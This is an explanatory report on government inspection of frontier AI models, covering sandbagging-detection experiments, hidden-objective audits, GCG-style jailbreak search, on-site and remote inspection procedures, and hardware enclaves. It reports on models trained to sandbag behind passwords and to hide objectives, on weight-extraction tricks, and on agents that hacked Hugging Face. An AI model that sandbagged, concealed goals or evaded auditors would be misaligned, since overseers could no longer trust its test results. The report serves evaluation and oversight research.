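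Adding noise is cruder. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage to the weights should make an honest model worse, but might break whatever holds a sandbagging model back before it breaks the underlying skill. They added a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They did this with five sets of random numbers and calculated

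φ = *m* / *b*,

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with any amount of it. The ratio can't fall below 1, because zero noise is one of the settings.

Models that were not deliberately underperforming had ratios close to 1. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 1.03 on school science questions when told to do its best, and 10.3 when told to fail. Some gaps were much narrower. On hazardous knowledge, Llama 8B had a ratio of 1.07 when it was not underperforming and 1.18 when it was. The method also worked on Mistral Large when the model had not been told to underperform, but had only been given a note saying that a high maths score would prevent its deployment.

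Gradients help an examiner find inputs that defeat a safeguard. The examiner writes a request the model should refuse, adds a string of arbitrary tokens, and chooses a compliant opening for the reply. The examiner then uses the gradient to identify which changes to the added tokens are most likely to make that opening more probable. A program tries a batch of these changes, keeps the best, and repeats. The search needs gradients, but the resulting input is ordinary text that anyone can type.

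The case for weight-level access is weakest here. Two of the five input attacks that Che and colleagues tested were gradient-guided searches, and fine-tuning matched or beat those too. Searching without gradients has also improved. In February 2026 UK AISI presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards for many different requests) against the best-defended systems. It learns from whether a filter blocks each attempt, so it needs only queries.

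### A blind test for sandbagging

The most demanding trial of these methods so far is a game that AISI ran with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a non-profit. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

The red team had trained two of the five models to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. One, code-named Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on hacking exercises. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

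In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged each honest model more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. The rules rewarded confidence, which may have inflated the percentages, but the ranking was also wrong.

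In phase two the team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. But the team judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, wrongly cleared it, and still suspected two of the honest models.

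Two out of five is a poor score, and the sample is too small to estimate a success rate. The evidence for training itself is stronger. In follow-up work after the game, training on a single correct example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. One example restored both sandbagging models to full performance on every task where they had been holding back. But training sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 points in one case, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less to a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training measures that whether or not the model was sandbagging.

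Probes did better than the team realised. They gave clearly raised scores on Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The noise results were disappointing, with an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not, which is much too close to settle an individual case.

The game shows most directly that tests using transcripts and prompts can fail against a model trained to evade them. It does not cleanly compare queries with weights, because the blue team held the weights throughout and the two phases differed in the methods it could use. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

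A model that sandbagged of its own accord might be easier to catch, since it would probably have to work out when to do it, perhaps in writing. It might also be harder to retrain than one with a password. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched its records of past tests for signs of sandbagging and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because Cedar's transcripts also looked innocent.

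### Where query methods did better

Not every experiment favours deeper access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) scaled up a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). In the 2025 game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high marks from the system that graded it, whatever users wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with the weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the one that could only query the model did not.

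This is weaker evidence for weight-level access than it appears, because only one team worked without that access, and that team also lacked the training data. A team that can search the training data for the source of the model's unwanted behavior has a large advantage, whether or not it has access to the weights.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which made it possible to repeat the investigation thousands of times. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

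The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which works through queries. A helper model writes many fragments of plain text, and the target continues them without the usual chat format, which seems to weaken the effect of its training to keep quiet. The next two tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 per cent, also used queries. One made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other supplied the opening words of the target's reply.

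Tools that read or changed the activations did less well. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the more effective training against confession, they did slightly worse than plain chat. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent because the models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

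A query can replace an internal probe, as it did with a model that gave only favourable feedback to Anthropic researchers. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. Instead, the agent had the model write users' messages, and many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

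Advocates of query testing can fairly cite these results, with some reservations. Ordinary chat products do not let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply, so the best-performing methods need more query access than the public gets. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real inspector also has no answer key to show which of ten guesses is right. Most importantly, the agent could not fine-tune the target, the technique that did best in the experiments on hidden ability.

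The results on hidden behaviour and hidden ability are therefore compatible. A bias or a habit of flattery has to appear in a model's replies to do harm, so testing with enough varied prompts has a fair chance of catching it. A suppressed skill, however, may not appear in any reply until something removes the suppression.

Access to a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, also makes a large difference. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models. When the auditor could use only queries, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. A developer that withholds the chain of thought, as OpenAI did when AISI tested GPT-5 for sabotage, may weaken a query tester more than one that withholds the activations.

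### Matching the access to the question

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued largely from what was technically possible. Experiments since then support them on hidden ability, but much less on hidden behaviour. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, turned the general demand for more access into three levels. They had in mind the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

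| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought, earlier training snapshots and filters on or off | Basic facts about training data and the developer's own tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the tester's data, output probabilities and filter responses | AL1, plus a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
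| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, freer forms of fine-tuning and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the European code and think companies could offer AL2 now. AL3 is more experimental, and as far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. Companies can mix the levels, but deeper access does not make up for a lack of time. AISI's blue team had permission to train Oak and still missed it because they ran out of time.

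Fine-tuning falls in the middle access level, AL2. It has revealed more hidden ability than any other technique, and a developer can offer it without exposing activations or gradients. A government therefore probably gains more by moving from AL1 to AL2 than from AL2 to AL3, at least until probes become more reliable.

A government can use queries to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether its filters hold up and whether it cheats, if it gets the helpful-only version and the chain of thought. It needs access to the weights to establish whether an unlearned skill is gone, what a thief could train the model to do, or whether a low score reflects the most the model can do. It also needs that access to look for internal signs of deception, though those signs are not yet reliable enough to decide whether to release a model.

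The examiner doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of these methods, because the developer's servers can run them all. Tice and colleagues designed even the noise test for an examiner who can alter the weights but not see their values. AISI's blue team received the raw weights of its five models, but it could have run the same training and probes remotely on a machine that someone else controlled.

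## The case for inspection while the weights stay with the developer

Supporters of in-custody inspection see no need for the government to hold a copy of the weights, because the developer's own machines can run every test that requires them. Examiners could test the model as thoroughly as they need to without creating a second copy that someone could steal, and the developer's trade secrets would stay on its premises. Casper and colleagues expect technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the risk of a leak to about the level developers already accept. They think employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

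### Who would do the inspecting

Most of the detailed proposals rely on private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours them partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require a developer to engage independent evaluators, who could use its most capable models but not copy or keep confidential information. Anthropic adds that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace these evaluators.

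Terms that suit a private auditor may not suit an official. An auditor can sign a non-disclosure agreement and lose its accreditation for breaking it, but a regulator can hardly promise to keep what it finds from its own enforcement lawyers. A security agency also has secrets to protect, such as classified hacking tests that the developer's staff have no clearance to read. Those tests would stay with the agency in a government data centre. On the developer's premises, the agency would need either a machine that the developer's staff could not inspect or developer staff with clearances.

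### An on-site inspection, step by step

Standards for this kind of inspection are at an early stage, but most of their components exist in other industries or in plans for protecting weights.

The two sides first agree on the scope in writing: which model, which methods, how many days, how much computing power, and who settles disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the agreement also state how inspectors may store and use what they learn, and when the developer may restrict or withdraw access. Inspectors may discover the important question only after they start, so they need a way to widen the scope.

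The developer vets the inspectors. Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening, non-disclosure agreements and escorts, all routine in other industries. Casper and colleagues doubted that a company could enforce its rules on outside auditors as firmly as on its own employees. This is less of a worry with officials, because the government can prosecute them for leaking a trade secret.

The inspectors hand in their phones, laptops and storage devices at the door. They work at an isolated workstation that the developer owns and monitors. Their accounts allow only what the agreed tests require, and expire automatically when the visit ends.

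The inspectors send their code ahead for screening. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for protecting weights against the best-resourced state hackers, requires every system with direct access to the weights, including those for fine-tuning and interpretability research, to be in an isolated zone inside a single facility. Code can run there only if it has passed testing and carries an approved signature. An inspector's code could go through the same process as an employee's. The screener would look for anything that writes the weights to a file, opens a network connection or returns far more data than the test needs.

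Screening also lets the developer see what the inspectors are testing. This conflicts with another recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that the company should be unable to watch or influence the tests, so that it cannot train its models to pass them. A partial solution is the "clean team" used in company mergers, a few people who may see confidential material but take no part in the decisions it could affect. A security engineer on such a team could approve the code without telling the people who train the model.

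Once the code is signed, the developer's operator runs it on the machines that hold the weights, and the results appear on the inspectors' screens. If the inspectors want to change anything beyond a few agreed settings, the new version goes back for screening.

Before any results leave the room, a reviewer checks them for pieces of the weights and other secrets. This check can be quick when the results are a short table of scores, which is far too small to contain a model. The model's answers about pathogens need separate handling because they could be dangerous no matter who has them.

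The system logs who connected, which files they opened and what they ran. Both sides should keep a copy of the log, since the government could not rely on the developer's copy alone in a dispute. Finally, the developer deletes the fine-tuned versions, including backups and intermediate saves, while an inspector watches. These versions can be more dangerous than the original because the inspectors have trained them to do things the original would not do. Nobody can re-examine an altered model once it is deleted, but another team can recreate it if the inspectors keep their training examples, settings and random seeds.

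### A week-long example

Suppose five inspectors have a week to find out whether a new model's poor score on hazardous biology is genuine. This example uses invented scores, the training settings of Che and colleagues, and a model with the dimensions of Kimi K3. The inspectors have spent a month writing their code and testing it on an open-weight model, and the developer has already screened the code.

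On Monday they give 400 multiple-choice questions to a version of the model without refusal training. It scores 31 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing.

On Tuesday the inspectors fine-tune one copy on 128 biology examples, in 16 updates, and a second copy on 128 examples about tax law. The biology copy scores 59 per cent and the tax copy 33. The inspectors need the tax copy for comparison because a little training can also improve honest models, by 10 points in one case in AISI's auditing game. A gain of 28 points that appears only after training on biology is hard to explain unless the model already knew much of the subject.

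On Wednesday the inspectors use 2,000 true and false statements to build a linear probe for deception in the original model. For each statement they record the activations at one layer for the last token, which are 7,168 two-byte numbers. The full set is about 29 megabytes and stays on the developer's machines. The inspectors then apply the probe to Monday's exam. If it gives high scores on the biology questions the model got wrong and low scores on the history questions it got wrong, this suggests that the model was holding back. They would still have to rule out a quirk in the wording of the biology questions as the cause, since double negatives were enough to trigger AISI's probes.

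The inspectors keep Thursday free to fix anything that has gone wrong. A failed run may require new code, which must also be screened, and a developer that takes two days to screen it uses up the rest of the inspection. On Friday the reviewer clears the exam results and probe scores, which total well under a megabyte. The developer deletes the two fine-tuned copies, which would take up more than three terabytes at Kimi K3's file size. The inspectors leave with strong evidence of the model's knowledge and weaker evidence that the model was concealing it.

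A week is enough here only because the inspectors arrived with finished code. The European code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### How the remote form works

Inspectors can also stay in their own offices and send approved code to the developer's server, which runs it and returns limited outputs. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a research service that already works this way. Researchers write experiments using the NNsight software, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs them. Northeastern University developed NDIF in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

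A researcher writes ordinary code for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, inside a marked block. Before the code runs, NNsight turns it into a graph, a list of operations with links showing where each one takes a value from the model's calculation and where it puts one back. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF has already loaded the model across many chips, and it runs the researcher's operations in between the model's own. It returns only the values the researcher marked to be saved.

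In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and uses three lines of code to set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The system can also compute gradients, update weights and run training loops, so it could handle everything in the week-long example.

A graph is easier to screen than an ordinary program because it contains only operations from a known list. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for similar experiments, runs arbitrary code, so its users cannot safely share one running copy of a model.

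A graph made entirely of permitted operations can still extract weights. If an inspector sets a layer's input to a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the output is exactly one column of the layer's table of weights. The screener must therefore check the values an inspector sets as well as the values that come back. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that in the UK institute's early trial with Anthropic, both sides approved the evaluation code before it ran.

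A cap on outgoing data helps against anything the screener misses. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) suggests setting the cap so low that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years. At 100 megabytes a day, for example, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take almost 43 years to send out, while the results of the week-long inspection would fit easily into one day's allowance.

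NDIF hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download, so its record is weak evidence about protecting secret weights. Bau sees the current service as a pilot for commercial or regulatory use.

### Securing a remote inspection

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site inspection but consider it unfeasible for now, mainly for diplomatic reasons. States may suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are serious obstacles to the European Commission sending experts to California, but much less so to American officials inspecting an American company.

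For remote inspection, Tlaie and Farrell grade threats on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much deliberate intent the threat requires. A foreign state that breaks into the evaluators' systems ranks highest on both, and someone who accidentally posts an access key online ranks lowest on both. Phishing, unpatched software and an evaluator who stores login details insecurely fall in between. Careful handling of accounts and passwords would therefore remove a good part of the risk, though it would not stop a determined state.

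Several of the safeguards Tlaie and Farrell propose are ordinary security practice. Each person gets only the permissions their role requires. Isolated networks and slow connections make bulk theft more difficult to carry out and easier to notice. Tamper-proof logs record who did what, and digital signatures help show that nobody has replaced the model. The two authors also propose legal safeguards, including confidentiality training and contracts with clear penalties, but warn that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

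Some of the more mathematical techniques were not ready for frontier models when they were proposed as safeguards. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, was far from usable with large language models. It was unclear whether zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about a model without revealing the model, would work at that scale. Differential privacy, which was also proposed, adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out individual training examples. The noise would also make a borderline test score harder to interpret.

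### How much assurance an inspection gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access an examiner has. The AALs apply to the whole company, including its staff, its computing hardware and any models it uses only internally. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

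| Level | Duration | What it adds | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, staff interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
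| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced visits, tamper-evident records, physical tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but they take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they check a sample of the company's claims and can catch carelessness or selective reporting, but could still miss a model the company never mentioned. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced organisation actively trying to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

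Auditors had already run early pilots at AAL-1 when the paper appeared. For its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the research organisation METR used a broader mix of evidence: tests of models that companies had shared, information from those companies, and an embedded red-teaming exercise. This mix resembles the evidence required for AAL-2, but that does not show that METR's work met the standard.

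The week-long inspection in the example does not fit neatly into any of these levels because it examines the model more deeply than AAL-1 does but reveals almost nothing about the rest of the company. This may be enough for a government that only wants to know what one model can do. A government that suspects the company of hiding a more dangerous model needs at least AAL-3, since a copy of the weights it already knows about would not help it find the hidden model.

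### Delay, censorship and limited computing power

The main practical objection is that the developer controls the building, so it can delay approvals, censor what leaves the room, or provide too little computing power. METR's visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how this works in practice, although METR examined records of AI agents' behaviour rather than weights. OpenAI had invited outsiders to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

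Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI also raised their limit for running its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them free credits, of which they used about $400,000. That amount is within the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 audit. A less cooperative company could have severely hampered the work by withholding the credits.

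OpenAI kept tighter control over the scope and the published report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed dates as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

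OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the visit. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

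OpenAI could have refused the visit, and a law could give inspectors a stronger position. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends rapid independent mediation of disputes, and would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Anthropic's framework is tougher. It would treat giving the evaluator too little time or access as a violation, and a government agency could seek to block the developer's next models until the developer fixed the problem. A developer that otherwise has little reason to hurry the screening would then risk delaying its own releases by dragging it out.

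Anthropic also proposes that evaluators publish their opinion of whether a company's redactions were appropriate. In a government inspection, what officials can take back to their own agency matters more. A developer has good reason to keep weights from leaving the building and details of its architecture out of a public report, but that doesn't justify hiding a finding from the agency that ordered the inspection. The law could limit the review of what inspectors take out of the building to checking for weights and other technical secrets, let the conclusions go straight to the agency, and leave disputes over the public version for later.

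### Staff and facilities

Governments may also lack people with the skills to inspect a frontier model. In-custody inspection eases this problem somewhat, because the developer's engineers already keep the model running. A government with its own copy would need engineers for that as well.

Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are another possible source of staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that they independently assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and do not rely on developers for funding. The proposal is not specifically about in-custody inspection, but the centres' staff could work at a developer's premises. Supporters of a government copy could equally argue that the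 centres' secure facilities are a good place to keep one.

Inspections also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that the two sides need not renegotiate every detail.

A smaller developer may have no isolated room and nobody to screen code, but size thresholds exempt most such companies. Anthropic's proposal covers only companies large enough to afford a secure room. They must have developed a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and must either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

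The remaining case is a small company with an unusually dangerous model. Bau envisions neutral hosts, which are service providers with no stake in the outcome. One of these could run the model for both the developer and the inspectors. The weights would move to the host's machines, but the developer would still have custody if it controlled who could access them and when the host had to delete them. The weights might even be safer there, since a company that cannot secure a room for inspectors probably doesn't guard its weights well either.

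## The case for hardware enclaves that neither side controls alone

In-custody inspection keeps the weights secret from the government, but the developer sees much of the government's tests, because its staff screen the inspectors' code and its servers process every question. Giving the government its own copy would keep the tests secret but not the weights. A hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor, is meant to keep both secret and release only the agreed results.

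### Why a government would hide its tests

Test questions that a developer has seen can end up in its training data, even if nobody intends it. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research that they read as strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises to keep no records lower the risk, but an evaluator cannot check whether the developer has honoured them.

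Leaked test questions usually make a model look more capable than it is, but leaked questions about dangerous knowledge can make it look safer than it is. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to fail them and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Some government tests also contain sensitive information. A classified hacking exercise, for example, may describe weaknesses in real networks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as cases where secrecy is particularly important.

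### How both sides come to trust the machine

An enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming which public keys belong to its genuine chips. According to Trask and colleagues, this security fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

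The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the secrets out itself, so both sides need to know exactly what is running. The machine therefore measures the software as it loads. Each layer, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, computes a *hash* of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip combines the hashes into a running record, typically by the rule

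*r*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*s*ₙ)),

where *s*ₙ is the *n*th layer of software, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each record depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can replace a layer, or load the layers in a different order, and still arrive at the same final record.

The chip then signs a report, called the attestation, that contains this record and the chip's firmware version. The report also repeats a random number that the person checking has just chosen, which proves that the report is not an old one. It also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with this key, so the developer can send the weights over an ordinary network.

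Both sides have to connect the software's hash to source code they have read, because no one can work out from a hash what the software does. This requires a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. If someone has substituted different software, a single honest person who compiles the source code and gets a different hash is enough to expose it.

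*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains the danger of letting one side build the software alone. If the model's owner builds it, the other side can't be sure the owner hasn't added a function that reveals the data. The owner has the same worry about the weights if someone else builds it. Where a build isn't reproducible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, or both sides can use a program that an independent organisation has built and vouched for.

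The chip's firmware is closed, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for that layer. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the attestation also depends on the manufacturer. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so a machine's operator can't use it to target one victim.

The weights and tests enter the enclave only after these checks. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights are stored encrypted outside the enclave, and a key service holds the decryption key. The enclave sends the service its attestation. If every measurement matches the expected value, the service encrypts that key with the enclave's public key and sends the encrypted key back. A government could release its tests in the same way.

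The key service then becomes a target. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company could change the rule on who gets the key and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when someone needs it. Under RAND's security levels, the key for models that need the strongest protection would be created inside an enclave and never leave it.

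### When the code is secret too

Both sides are supposed to read all the code before it runs, but some of the code is secret. The developer's program for running the model reveals the model's architecture, and the government's grading program may reveal what the government is looking for.

Trask and colleagues start with a simpler problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each reads the program, checks the attestation and submits a balance. This works because the program contains no secrets, whereas a model evaluation needs code from both sides that neither wants to show the other.

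The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions on an approved list, such as those in a public software library that add or multiply tables of numbers, and nothing on the list can reach the network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code obeys the list. The government can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't send the government's questions out.

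Even with the approved list, grading code that has access to the model's internals could hide pieces of the weights in its results without using the network, much as permitted operations can be used to extract weights from a remote research service. The two sides therefore still have to agree on the form and size of the results, which is easy for a table of scores and harder for a test that returns activations.

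OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has built a program called PySyft to manage the whole procedure. One side launches and pays for the enclave, and can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side can publish a fake model or a fake set of questions so that the other can write and debug its code. Both sides upload their real material and code and review what they are allowed to see. Nothing runs until both have approved it, and they choose beforehand who will receive the result.

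### Two pilots

OpenMined ran the 2024 trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used public stand-ins for their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the set-up in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The institute used only five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, as its questions, and Anthropic used GPT-2 as its model. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with its own protected mode. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

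Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. A real inspection would probably take far longer, because lawyers and security staff on both sides would have something to protect. The researcher running the test could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which the developer of a secret model would not want.

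OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its main goal because neither organisation used the enclave to protect real secrets. Google DeepMind did use an enclave for that purpose in the summer of 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, carried out the evaluation.

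AVERI took its questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave was one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent in the weights, and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts. In the general design, the enclave releases only overall scores, but in this pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them.

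Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This test is the closer precedent for government inspection because a state-backed institute examined a company's secret model without showing the company its prompts.

Neither evaluation produced a public score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Trask and colleagues report no timings either. They put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100 rather than measuring it in the pilot. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations can agree to put real secrets into an enclave and complete a test, but not of how quickly the test ran, and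 outsiders can't compare its results with those of an ordinary evaluation.

### Google's part in the verification

The Gemini pilot also fell short of the design in ways that mostly favoured Google. The design called for AVERI to be able either to read Google's code or to confine it to approved operations. Making Gemini run entirely on public software libraries was too much work, so the enclave ran some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

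The enclave's operating system has public source code, and outsiders have validated Google's process for building it. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce one. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google thus owned the model and the data centre, wrote code that nobody else could check, and ran part of the verification. AVERI still had good protection against the ordinary risk that its questions would end up in a training set through somebody's logs, but weaker protection if Google was determined to read them. Readers therefore have to trust Google for part of the claim by Isaac and colleagues that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

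A private benchmark owner can reasonably accept those terms. An intelligence agency with classified tests probably couldn't, and would want a different company to host the machine and verify the attestation. The 2024 pilot came closer to this, with Microsoft as host and Microsoft and NVIDIA as verifiers, but it involved no real secrets. A trial with both a neutral host and real secrets would be more demanding than either of the two so far.

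Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost, as the main remaining bottleneck, which also arises in in-custody inspection. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

### Larger models and deeper tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one H100. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would need at least 20 H100s to hold the weights alone, and more to run the model. Those chips exchange intermediate results, so the protection has to cover every connection between them. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many chips as their next milestone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between chips out of their design guide, and the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of traffic between chips could reveal proprietary details. This is probably the most important engineering gap,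 because governments most want to test frontier models.

The pilots also tested the models only through prompts. An enclave can in principle support any of the weight-level methods, because it holds the weights in readable form. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by Alejandro Tlaie of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors capture and steer a model's activations inside an enclave, with controls on what data leaves. Fine-tuning should also be possible, though it needs more memory than answering questions and therefore more protected chips.

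Tests of AI agents are harder to run inside an enclave. A hacking exercise needs tools and a simulated network. All of that software would have to go inside the enclave, both sides would have to review it, and each added program could introduce a flaw. An enclave suits a fixed set of confidential questions better than a long exercise in which the model acts on its surroundings.

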